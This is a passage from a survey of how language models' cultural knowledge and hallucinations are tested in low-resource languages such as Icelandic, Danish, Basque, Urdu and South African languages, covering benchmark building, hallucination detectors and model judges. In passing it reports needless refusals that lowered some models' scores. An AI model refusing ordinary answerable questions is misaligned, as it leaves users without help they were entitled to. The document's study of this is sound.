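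### Low accuracy and hallucination

None of the main scores above is a hallucination rate, because a model can fail a question without stating something false. It may say that it doesn't know, or answer in a form that the scoring program can't read.

Multiple-choice tests hide the difference between a model that declines to answer and one that invents an answer. For BertaQA, Etxaniz and colleagues told the commercial models always to reply with A, B or C, so a model couldn't decline to answer, and it couldn't invent a village that wasn't on the list, as it might for an ordinary user.

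Suppose two models each answer 500 open questions about local history.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 300 |
| False, stated with confidence | 180 | 40 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 36% | 8% |
| False answers, as a share of attempted answers | 37.5% | 11.8% |

Both models have the same accuracy, but A gives a false answer four and a half times as often. If users recognize one false answer in 20, about 171 of A's errors and 38 of B's go unnoticed. If the test instead offered three options, and both models guessed at random on the 200 questions whose answers they don't know, each would get about 67 of them right by luck and score 73% overall. The results would then show no difference between the two models.

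B's drawback is that it leaves 160 questions unanswered, and someone who could easily check the answers might prefer a model that attempts them. Leaving a question unanswered is more useful when it is a local question in a small language, where answers are hard to check.

Open-ended questions reveal when a model invents an answer, but only if someone reads the wrong answers. Kunz reports that smaller models often invented plausible answers. Gemma-3-4B, for example, described O-Ringen, a Swedish orienteering event, as a competition in martial arts and obstacle courses. Chelombitko and colleagues say that the wrong answers in their mythology test included refusals and hedges, so its 74% failure rate overstates the hallucination rate. In Veselovsky and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined 64% of the questions about cities when given no cultural context. Most other models in that test failed to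 give a valid answer less than 1% of the time.

Some very low scores don't reflect a lack of knowledge. In the 31-language test, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 19.7% and the version trained for chat scored 2.5%, though chat training is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute such results partly to needless refusals and failures to follow the required format. They also had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of some comparisons because their program couldn't read its English answers, which resulted in a score of 4.8% in English.

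A reply can also be scored as correct when it contains a hallucination. Asked in Swedish what Sven-Göran Eriksson did for a living, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that he was a football coach, but falsely added that he had coached Leeds United, Aston Villa and the German national team. Kunz's scoring program checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the text, so it counted the whole reply as correct.

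### Trivia, culture and training data

Knowing when a reservoir opened or who sang a television theme is only a small part of knowing a culture. Test-makers like trivia because each question has one short answer that a program can score. Customs, such as how people address an older relative or what they bring to a funeral, are harder to test this way and may matter more to users. A model could do well on every test described here and still give bad advice about such customs.

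Somebody also has to decide what counts as culture. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the Danish canon reflects its committee's judgment in 2006 and favours officially recognized works over everyday life. They criticize another Danish test, DaKultur, for including questions that invite stereotypes, such as what Danes order at a café. But a newcomer to Denmark may find the answer more useful than the name of an 18th-century composer. The canon is more practical for finding hallucinations because a claim about who composed a piece is clearly true or false.

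Local questions also lose some of their value if models have seen the answers in training. Both Daisy and the 31-language test take their questions from Wikipedia, so they leave out local facts that nobody has added to it, and models probably do even worse on those. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for the exact wording of some BertaQA questions and found no matches, which suggests that the models of 2024 hadn't seen them. But BertaQA has been public since then, and newer models may have trained on it, so part of the improvement in later scores could come from memorizing the test.

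Nielsen and colleagues reasonably point out that memorization can't explain much of scores as low as theirs, but that argument wouldn't apply to a future model that scored 95%. Hupkes and Bogoychev guarded against memorization by keeping half of their questions private. The private questions cover less-visited Wikipedia pages and were meant to be harder, so the slightly lower scores on them (21% on average, compared with 24% on the public half) are not a sign of cheating. A much larger gap in a newer model would be a sign of it.

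## How is a cultural test built when native reviewers are few?

When few native speakers are available, researchers can have a language model write the questions and a person check them. *WikiQA-IS* (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to produce 2,000 questions and answers on Icelandic culture and history with a single reviewer. The test covers little that Icelandic Wikipedia doesn't, and nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. *DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025), by contrast, had 63 native Danish speakers write the questions and judge the answers. They asked about customs that rarely come up in trivia tests, but testing each new model requires new judges.

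### From article to question

Most of the Icelandic group work at Miðeind, a language technology company. They started with the 41,569 Icelandic Wikipedia articles of at least 250 characters and 6,672 longer news items from RÚV, the national broadcaster. They gave each text to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and asked for one general question with a short answer if the text related to Icelandic culture or history.

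The model that wrote the questions had instructions to avoid asking about the text itself or current circumstances, and to include a date wherever time matters. Without these instructions, it might have written "Who is the president?", whose answer changes every few years.

GPT-4 Turbo also scored each question and each source text from 0 to 1 for quality and for relevance to Iceland. The researchers kept a question only if both scores were at least 0.7, a threshold they chose by intuition after looking at examples. An Icelandic correction program then changed 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo understood Icelandic well but often got noun endings wrong, which may explain why more answers were changed, since many are probably little more than a name or a noun.

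### One reviewer

A native speaker with a bachelor's degree in linguistics then reviewed as many of the remaining pairs as time allowed, discarding some and correcting others.

| Source | Texts | Passed the score filter | Reviewed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 41,569 | 12,119 (29%) | 2,116 | 1,900 (89.8%) |
| RÚV news | 6,672 | 1,322 (20%) | 274 | 100 (36.5%) |

Arnardóttir and colleagues take the 89.8% as evidence that the automatic part works well. But the reviewer had to correct most of the pairs that survived, sometimes substantially, which means far fewer were usable as the model wrote them. This matters to anyone who downloads the dataset, because it also includes more than 11,000 pairs that passed the filter without being reviewed.

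One person could review this much because the source text was at hand. The reviewer only had to check whether the article supported the answer, without needing to know when a bishop died. If the article gave the wrong year, the review would miss the error and the answer key would repeat it.

A second reviewer would have caught more errors and made it possible to estimate how many remained. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faulty pairs and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer found 60% of the first one's errors, so those 30 are probably about 60% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together the two found 46, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, which isn't true if both rely on the same mistaken article.

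Cultural tests often rely on only one or two reviewers. According to *CulturalBench* (2024), two people checked each question in CVQA, a test about pictures, and one of them had written the question. NormAd, a test of social norms, also used two reviewers, but they verified only 480 of about 2,600 questions.

### A second look at the Icelandic questions

Three Icelandic linguists later rechecked a sample of 200 question-answer pairs from WikiQA-IS, labelling each one valid, flawed or severely flawed. They were on the research team for *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), an audit of twelve Icelandic tests. They judged WikiQA-IS much better than the Icelandic part of MultiWikiQA, where fewer than half of 250 sampled questions were valid, but still found errors in WikiQA-IS that could affect a model's score.

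The three reviewers agreed only moderately about WikiQA-IS (0.54 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa), so even specialists often differ on whether a question is flawed, or how badly. A test checked by one reviewer follows that person's standard, and its users can't tell where other reviewers would have decided differently.

WikiQA-IS may be of better quality because of its reviewer, but it also had a score filter and a correction program, and a different model wrote its questions. The linguists also knew which tests were machine-made, which may have made them stricter with MultiWikiQA.

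Their result also makes Thoresen and Smart's Icelandic hallucination rates less reliable, because those rates come from MultiWikiQA. One of its questions is about the parents of "Sigurjón Nordal", but the accompanying passage is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and never mentions him. A model may well give a strange answer, and a detector may flag it. If the English questions are better, bad Icelandic questions could therefore explain part of the difference between the two languages. The size of this effect is unknown, since many of the flaws may be spelling or grammar mistakes that don't prevent a model from understanding the question.

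### GPT-4o as the grader

Models write their own answers to the WikiQA-IS questions, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rates each one against the reference answer as poor (0 points), fair (0.5) or excellent (1). A correct answer in English counts as poor.

Arnardóttir and colleagues tested this grader by having people rate 100 answers by GPT-4o itself and 100 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement between GPT-4o and each person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 to 0.91 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.75 to 0.82 for Claude's. These values are high, though comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it without one.

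Nearly all the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human raters were by one step. In most cases where a person gave the higher rating, the answer was at least partly right but included extra information, which GPT-4o penalized more heavily. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they said to disregard information beyond the reference answer but also listed irrelevant information as a reason to rate an answer as fair.

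GPT-4o doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers. Converted to points out of 100, its ratings of them average 49.5, while the human ratings average 53.0. For Claude's answers, GPT-4o's ratings average 49.5 and the human ratings 51.3.

In a few cases, GPT-4o seems to have relied on information about Iceland that wasn't in the reference. Suppose the reference gives "Þingvellir" as the place where the parliament first met, and a model's answer is "við Öxará" ("by the Öxará"), the river that runs through the site. A person who knows only the reference would rate this answer "poor", while a grader with information about the river might rate it "fair". In about half of the ten cases that GPT-4o rated "fair" and a person rated "poor", the answer was correct but the person couldn't have confirmed it from the reference.

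In those cases GPT-4o's extra knowledge made the grade more accurate. But GPT-4o scored only 38.0 on this test, so its knowledge of Iceland is a poor substitute for the answer key. Arnardóttir and colleagues consider the effect limited because GPT-4o rated an answer as excellent only when it matched the reference in meaning. In one case, a human rater marked as poor an answer that GPT-4o had rated as excellent.

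### Scores so far

In the original study, whose results are now dated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of the 30 models, 44.7, just ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 44.5. The best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 33.8, and most open models scored below 10.

By June 2025 the highest score on Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* had risen to 52.7, apparently for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model scored 91% on inflecting Icelandic adjectives and nouns and 94% on a multiple-choice reading comprehension test. Scores for the strongest models of 2026 don't seem to be public, so it's hard to say whether the test is still difficult.

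It's also unclear exactly what the scores measure. People rated 100 of GPT-4o's answers, and those ratings work out to 49.5 points on the stated scale, but the model's published score on the whole test is 38.0. A random sample of 100 would rarely be that far off. Perhaps the sampled questions were easier, or the published score counts only excellent answers, which made up 39% of the sample. As with the other cultural tests, the points a model loses can't be read as a hallucination rate.

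EuroEval, a leaderboard for European languages, turned the same questions into a multiple-choice test by having a model write three wrong options for each. If one of these supposedly wrong options is also true, a model being tested can lose a point for a correct answer. Ingimundarson and colleagues couldn't include the multiple-choice version in their audit because EuroEval hasn't published it.

### The questions no model could answer

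Of the 2,000 questions, 761 received no excellent answer from any of the 30 models, and 488 received no fair or excellent answer. Questions about people were the hardest. In the published breakdown, which covers 1,900 questions, 35% of those about people received no fair or excellent answer, compared with 24% of those about times or places and 17% of those about objects. Arnardóttir and colleagues link this to hallucination, since many of these people probably appear very rarely in training data.

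Some of the 488 questions may be there because the answer key is wrong. A model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so faulty questions tend to end up among the hardest. If 3% of the 1,900 answers were wrong and no model gave the same wrong answers, those 57 questions would make up 12% of the 488. A second reviewer with little time would do well to check the 488 first. This check could still miss errors copied from Wikipedia if the models had learned them too.

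### Danes ask and judge

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put their Danish study on an open website for two months and advertised it mainly at universities and colleges. Participants typed a question or task that required knowledge of Danish culture. Three models answered in shuffled order, and the participant accepted or rejected each answer. This produced 1,038 rated answers to about 346 prompts, or five or six prompts per person. Five other Danish speakers divided up the material and removed the roughly 5% of prompts that didn't depend on Danish culture.

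People asked whether herring can go on French bread, what to bring to a Danish beach and whether a cyclist may turn left at a traffic light. One asked what you do with a 25-year-old who is single. (By tradition, friends cover the person in cinnamon.)

All three models were versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Two of them had learned to follow instructions in Danish from machine-translated examples, and participants accepted 14% and 15% of their answers. The third, SnakModel, had first trained on ordinary Danish text, and participants accepted 42%. Participants usually rejected answers because the facts were wrong or incomplete, and almost never because the Danish was poor.

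Translated instructions were enough to make the Danish models answer in Danish, but they added little knowledge of Denmark. In the Basque results, models could also write the language without knowing much about the place. Danish text helped most with food and traditions, where SnakModel's acceptance rate was more than ten times that of the other models.

The rejection rate isn't a hallucination rate either. In an example from the study's website, a model suggests that having a bike is the easiest way to get around Copenhagen. The comment is that this isn't possible for everyone, which makes the answer incomplete at worst.

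### What each approach leaves out

Of the 2,000 questions in WikiQA-IS, 1,900 come from Wikipedia and 100 from the news. Arnardóttir and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Wikipedia leaves out oral traditions, recent culture and specialist research. As with other tests based on Wikipedia, the scores may therefore overstate how much models know about Iceland.

The kinds of question are also limited. About 35% of the Wikipedia questions are about a person and 30% are about when something happened. A model that must produce one question with one short, unambiguous answer won't write one about what to do with a single 25-year-old. Nielsen and colleagues also had a model write the questions for their Danish test, and *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test about India, still uses this method. It has a model act as an "expert quizmaster" and write difficult trivia whose answers are one to five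 words copied exactly from a text.

The score filter may also have removed good questions. The reviewer saw only questions that GPT-4 Turbo had rated highly. If the model underrated articles on village customs, for instance, those customs would be missing from the test and nobody would notice. A native speaker could check this by reading a few hundred of the discarded questions.

The Danish participants avoided political and moral controversy even though they were anonymous, and they seldom asked how to behave in a difficult situation, probably because such prompts take longer to write. Copenhagen and its surroundings were overrepresented, and the study lacked participants under 20 and over 70, so it probably missed questions that someone who grew up in a fishing town in the 1950s would have asked.

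DaKultur also relies on one person to judge each answer, the participant who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks when Southern Jutland was reunited with Denmark, but has forgotten that it was in 1920, might accept a wrong year. However, a participant's misconceptions affect only about 16 ratings on average, while the Icelandic reviewer's could affect the whole answer key.

### Native speakers' time

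Neither group reports how much money or native speakers' time its test required. Arnardóttir and colleagues estimate that their experiments took about 10 hours of computing on graphics processors for OpenAI's models and at most 20 for the other models, which is little compared with the human work.

Guesses about how long each task took still allow a rough comparison. If the Icelandic reviewer spent three minutes on each of the 2,390 pairs, the review took about 120 hours. If the Danes spent two minutes writing each prompt and one minute rating each answer, they needed about 12 hours for the prompts and 6 hours for each model. On these assumptions, the Danish approach takes less of native speakers' time for up to 18 models. For the 59 models that Ingimundarson and colleagues counted on Miðeind's leaderboard in October 2025, the Danish approach would take about 350 hours, while the Icelandic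 test would still take about 120.

The Danish approach takes less work at first, partly because it uses fewer questions. With 346 prompts, a score near 50% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, compared with about two for 1,900 questions. Native speakers can also write a whole test by hand, as Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson (2025) did for knowledge of the language itself in *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models*. A small team that wants to compare many models on facts would probably make better use of its limited time with a model-written test and a second reviewer for the hardest questions. Asking 60 Danes would be more informative if the team wants to know whether one chatbot is useful to them.

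## Can automatic detectors find the errors that people miss?

Automatic detectors can find many of a model's false answers in low-resource languages, but they tend to miss the ones that the model gives consistently. Most detectors also need resources such as labelled answers or a text to check against, which these languages often lack.

### Sampling, internal states and reference texts

Sampling detectors assume that a model repeats an answer it knows and varies one it is guessing. The detector asks the same question many times, with the model set to choose its words more randomly than usual, and measures how much the answers disagree. One such method, SelfCheckGPT, compares their wording. Another, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes

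$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the answers in group *k*, usually weighted by how probable the model found each one. If all the answers fall into one group, *H* is 0.

A sampling detector needs no labelled data or reference text, so people can use it in any language that the model writes. But semantic entropy needs a program that detects when two answers in that language mean the same thing. SelfCheckGPT doesn't need one, but it may count different forms of the same word as disagreement, such as "Þingvellir" and "Þingvöllum".

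Internal-state detectors predict whether a model's answer is right from the numbers the model computes while producing it. To build one, researchers ask the model thousands of questions with known answers, record some of these numbers, label each answer as right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the numbers. This requires labelled answers, preferably in the target language, and access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

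Reference detectors search for a text on the subject of the question and mark the parts of the answer that the text contradicts or doesn't support. The classifiers used to measure hallucination rates for 30 languages and for Icelandic make the same comparison, but they are given the text instead of searching for it. A reference detector needs a text that covers the subject and a program that can read both the text and the answer. The text can be in a different language from the answer, but for many local questions there won't be a suitable text in any language.

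### Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta and colleagues tested two sampling detectors and one internal-state detector. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two from Mistral and two from Meta's Llama family. Three of the five tasks, given in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, asked for a place's capital, country or official language. The other two were multiple-choice exams in science and the humanities, given in the same languages except Urdu.

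Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50. The table gives averages over the four models for questions about capitals.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| Internal states, trained on the same language | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
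| Internal states, trained on English only | 80 | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| Semantic entropy | 71 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 59 |

The models' accuracy was two thirds lower in Urdu than in English, but the score of the internal-state detector trained on Urdu was only an eighth lower. Datta and colleagues conclude that the drop in detectors' performance is often several times smaller than the drop in the models' accuracy.

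This comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because a model's accuracy can fall to 0 but a useless detector still scores 50. Counting only the points above 50, the internal-state detector's score fell by a third in Urdu (from 30 to 20) and semantic entropy's fell by more than half (from 21 to 9). The models' accuracy fell by a larger proportion than either score, though only slightly more than semantic entropy's.

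The detectors also did worse on the exams. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model got 26% of the Bengali humanities questions right, about what guessing among four options would give, and its internal-state detectors scored 51 and 52. If a model picks at random, no detector could do much better, because nothing inside the model distinguishes its correct guesses from its wrong ones.

Spelling differences probably exaggerate the fall in accuracy. A program marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer letter for letter, ignoring upper and lower case. When a person checked 50 of the largest model's answers about capital cities in each language, the program had graded 90% correctly in English and 80% in Urdu. Outside English, most of its mistakes were rejections of correct answers that were spelled differently, such as two Bengali versions of "Kingstown". If nearly all the Urdu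 mistakes were of this kind, the model's accuracy on capital cities in Urdu would be about 50%, not the reported 31%. The detectors were also trained on the program's grades, including the wrong ones.

SelfCheckGPT's results may depend on the number of samples. Datta and colleagues say that taking 10, 15 or 20 samples made almost no difference, and their figures support this for semantic entropy. But for the smaller Mistral model on English capitals, SelfCheckGPT scored 71 with 20 samples and averaged 58 over the three settings.

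Even a detector that works equally well in every language leaves users of a low-resource language worse off if the model answers less accurately in that language. Suppose the detector catches 70% of false answers and wrongly flags 30% of correct ones. If 77 of 100 English answers are correct, it leaves about 54 correct and 7 false answers unflagged, so 11% of the unflagged answers are false. If 26 of 100 Urdu answers are correct, it leaves about 18 correct and 22 false answers unflagged, so 55% are false.

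### Moving a detector to another language

The internal-state detector trained only on English was barely better than guessing in Urdu. To explain how this can happen, Datta and colleagues use a simplified case in which a single number represents the model's internal state. In English, the number is around 5 for correct answers and −5 for hallucinations. In Urdu, it is around −10 for correct answers and 10 for hallucinations. Zero separates correct answers from hallucinations in both languages, but a detector that learned from English that positive means correct would get nearly every Urdu answer wrong.

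Training on all five languages together brought the Urdu score back to 67, close to the 70 from training on Urdu alone. Each single-language detector had roughly 2,000 labelled answers per task. These were fairly easy to produce because GPT-4o-mini translated the questions and reference answers from English. The research team, which included native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, judged about 90% of a sample of the translations correct. However, translation can only supply labels for facts already collected in English, so it helps little with local questions.

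*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found a milder version of the problem when moving detectors between English and Arabic. Detectors for all six models got worse, but the signals still carried over for most models. Detectors for the multilingual models Phi-4-mini and Aya transferred better than those for two Arabic-focused models. The paper also rescaled the internal measurements separately for each language, which may have removed some of the mismatch. Rescaling needs a set of answers in the target language but no labels, so it could be useful where native speakers are scarce.

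### Planted errors in South African government texts

*Multi-Hall-SA*, by Sello Ralethe and Jan Buys, tests whether a model can recognize a false statement in a given text. It covers English and four official languages of South Africa: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho.

Ralethe and Buys took texts from the government's website that exist in English and in the other languages. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract matching statements and change one detail in the same way in both languages. In one example, the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance changed from six months to two years. Other changes replaced a government department, a percentage or a city. The test has 3,500 statements per language, half of them false.

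Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters judged each statement, first without help and then with up to five related facts from a knowledge base. Each cell gives the F1 score without these facts, then with them.

| Model | English | isiZulu | isiXhosa | Sepedi | Sesotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 86 / 91 | 75 / 87 | 78 / 89 | 71 / 85 | 73 / 86 |
| Aya-101 | 78 / 84 | 70 / 80 | 73 / 81 | 67 / 78 | 69 / 79 |
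| T0++ | 76 / 82 | 64 / 78 | 68 / 80 | 59 / 75 | 62 / 76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 72 / 77 | 55 / 65 | 59 / 68 | 51 / 62 | 53 / 63 |

The earlier figure of up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations found than in English can't be derived from the F1 scores. The largest gap from English is 21 points, or 29% of the English score, for Llama 3.1 in Sepedi. A program that called every statement false would score 67, and Llama 3.1 without help scored lower in all four languages.

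The extra facts narrowed the average gap by about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. Ralethe and Buys give 59.4%, which also doesn't match their table. They describe the improvement as an upper limit because the search for relevant facts was close to ideal. A real system would sometimes find the wrong facts or none.

The models missed 22% of the planted errors that they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 5% of the true statements that they had accepted in English. Ralethe and Buys suggest that models are more likely to reject statements in English because English training texts receive more fact-checking. A simpler explanation is that a model tends to accept a statement it can't fully understand.

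A changed detail doesn't always make a statement false. One example changes "SASSA offices in Pretoria process social grant applications" to "SASSA offices in Durban". SASSA, South Africa's social security agency, serves the whole country, so the new version may well be true. This affects English as much as the other languages, so it probably can't explain the gap between them, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

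### Doubt and knowledge

The two studies seem to disagree about whether detection suffers in smaller languages because they test different abilities. Suppose a model doesn't know when Iceland's parliament first met. If asked 20 times, it gives several different years, so a sampling detector flags the answer. If asked whether the false sentence "The Althing first met in 1262" is true, the same model has nothing to compare the year with and may accept it. Sampling can therefore reveal the same gap in knowledge that prevents the model from spotting the error in a text.

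A model with less knowledge of the subjects discussed in a language should be worse at detecting planted errors. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty won't necessarily do worse, because a model with less knowledge may show more of these signs.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The detectors that did best in Urdu had been trained on labelled Urdu answers, while the models in the South African test received no examples. There is also much more text in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in Sepedi. Since neither study ran both kinds of test in the same languages, it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

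### Mu-SHROOM's fourteen languages

The widest comparison of detectors is Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in which 43 teams had to mark the hallucinated parts of models' answers. Its organizers wrote questions from Wikipedia pages and chose fluent answers that seemed to contain errors (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). At least three people then marked the parts of each answer that Wikipedia didn't support.

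The score, intersection over union, is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If annotators mark "1262" and a detector marks "árið 1262" ("the year 1262"), the score is 4/9, or 0.44. The table also shows how much the annotators agreed with one another, on a related measure.

| Language | Annotators' agreement | Average team | Winning team |
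|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
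| Czech | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Teams did better on average in Catalan and Basque than in English and Spanish, but this is weak evidence that small languages are no harder, because the questions, models and annotators differed between languages. Average scores also correlate strongly with annotator agreement (about 0.8, calculated from the table). English, Spanish and Chinese had more annotators per answer, which lowers the agreement figure. The ranking may therefore reflect how clear the labels were more than how difficult the language is.

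The most useful resource was a reference text. About 53% of the submissions to SemEval-2025 Task 3 looked up outside information, and a randomly chosen submission that did so had a 70% chance of outscoring one that didn't. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) applied this approach in nine languages, including Basque, Czech and Finnish. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes the system that won in Arabic and Basque, in which one language model marked suspicious passages and three others voted on them.

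Every question in this contest came from a Wikipedia page that answered it, so detectors that looked things up always had a suitable reference to find, which they wouldn't have in ordinary use. Vázquez and colleagues report that even with this advantage, the top teams missed at least 20% of the hallucinated passages.

Basque answers also had unusually many language mistakes. In a separate sample of 100 answers per language, 68 Basque answers had fluency errors, compared with 1 in Spanish, and 46 had factual errors, compared with 66 in Spanish. A detector that confuses clumsy Basque with false statements would raise many false alarms on such clumsy answers, but the contest excluded most of them by selecting for fluency.

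The contest's 2026 successor is less useful for studying small languages. It tests models that interpret images, and only in English, French, Italian and Chinese (Vazquez, Sinha and Li, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*).

### When every sample agrees

Sampling detectors can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In the invented results below, a model answers the question about the parliament 20 times, and each answer counts equally.

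| Years given | Semantic entropy | Most common answer | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1262 (8 times), 930 (5), 1000 (4), 1117 (3) | 1.32 | False | Suspicious |
| 1262 (20 times) | 0 | False | Not suspicious |
| 930 (20 times) | 0 | True | Not suspicious |

The last two rows get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Taking 200 samples instead of 20 wouldn't help if the model always gives the same year.

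The detector would become nearly useless if its threshold were lowered enough to flag consistent answers too. Suppose 560 of 1,000 answers are consistent, and 60 of those are false. To catch the 60, the detector would have to flag all 560, and only 11% of those flags would be right.

A model could learn such a false claim from a single page, especially in a small language, where few other texts contradict it. It could also give the most familiar answer every time, for example by naming Reykjavík as the parliament's first meeting place because the parliament sits there now.

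It isn't known how common consistent errors are in small languages. The mythology test, in which models rarely repeated a wrong name, suggests that many errors are inconsistent. But semantic entropy's score of about 60 in Bengali and Urdu shows that disagreement only weakly predicted which answers were false. Consistent errors could be one reason, although correct answers that varied too much would also lower the score.

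Asking the question in a second language might expose some of these errors. In the Swedish test, there were many facts that a model could produce in only one of two languages, so a model that always gives 1262 in Icelandic might give 930 in English. The second question wouldn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages.

Checking answers against outside information is a more direct remedy. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, added such information to a version of SelfCheckGPT because the original relies on what the model already knows. Their methods averaged 0.53 across the contest's languages. A text that gives 930 would expose the error however often the model repeats 1262. But if the detector retrieves the same false page that the model learned from, it will miss the error.

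An internal-state detector might also catch consistent errors, since it learns from labels and doesn't depend on disagreement. But a false date that the model learned in the same way as thousands of true ones may produce no distinctive internal state.

### Labels from native speakers

Native speakers have checked several of the test sets for detectors, but often only the planted errors or the translations in them.

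| Test | Source of the labels | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Matching against translated answers | Samples of translations (team with native speakers of three languages) and of labels |
| *Multi-Hall-SA* | Errors planted by Claude | 500 pairs of statements per language (two native or near-native speakers each) |
| Vázquez and colleagues | Marks made by people | All test answers (at least three annotators each) |

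In the South African test, both annotators found a problem in about 8% of the pairs, so the labels are good but not perfect. Two native speakers per language also checked the planted errors in *HalluVerse25* (2025), a test set in English, Arabic and Turkish, and in its successor, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026). They agreed closely, with kappas of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.81 for the three languages in *HalluVerse25* and an average of 0.83 for *Halluverse-M^3*.

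It is easier to tell whether someone has changed a sentence than whether a model's own answer is true, especially when annotators can see the original, as they could in both sets. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that native speakers would agree as well about ordinary answers. Mu-SHROOM is closer to ordinary use because people marked errors that models made on their own. Its labels can be used to test all three kinds of detector directly in Basque, and *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) ran a sampling detector in all 14 languages. For isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho, the scores above cover only planted errors.

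## Can a language model grade answers that few people can read?

A language model can probably grade answers in a small language well enough to be useful if it has a correct answer to compare them with. Without one, it has to rely on its own knowledge of the language and the subject, and native speakers often disagree with its grades, especially on local culture. Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests of models released between 2023 and 2025, so the best models of 2026 may grade better than this evidence suggests.

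### How a model judge works

A model judge follows written instructions that usually contain the question, the answer to grade, the criteria and the required reply format. For example, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave their judges a passage, a question and an answer, and asked for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" with a short justification.

In direct scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time, either with a verdict or on a scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Fourteen models need 14 grades per question under direct scoring, but 91 comparisons if each model is compared with every other. Pairwise comparison also can't produce a hallucination rate. If one model gives 1262 as the year Iceland's parliament first met and another gives 1117, the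 judge may prefer either answer, though both are false.

Researchers can use both methods with or without a reference answer. If the reference gives the year as 930, the judge model only has to detect that 1262 is different. Without a reference, it has to recall the correct year itself.

Grading without a human-written reference is most tempting in languages where references and graders are scarce. Older scoring programs count the words an answer shares with a reference. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, point out that such references don't exist for most languages and are expensive to produce at scale. Human grading also takes a lot of time. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected about 90,000 human judgments in ten Indian languages, which could have taken about 7,600 hours at their estimate of five minutes each.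 GPT-4 graded the same material without anyone recruiting or training speakers.

But a shortage of native graders also makes it hard to check whether the judge grades well. Languages with few graders often have little text for the judge to have learned from, too.

### Thirty-three studies

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, as of November 2025. It found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned both language models and judging. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate output.

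| Among the 33 studies | Number |
|---|---|
| Include at least one low-resource language (classes 0 to 3) | 19 |
| Low-resource languages are at least half of those covered | 8 |
| Use a GPT model as a judge | 26 |
| Use GPT models as the only judges | 10 |
| Compare the judge with human or gold labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Check only whether the judge is consistent | 2 |
| Make no direct check of the judge | 8 |

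Gold labels are answers or grades that researchers treat as correct. Six of the eight studies that focus on low-resource languages mainly cover South Asian languages. None of the 33 studies includes an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

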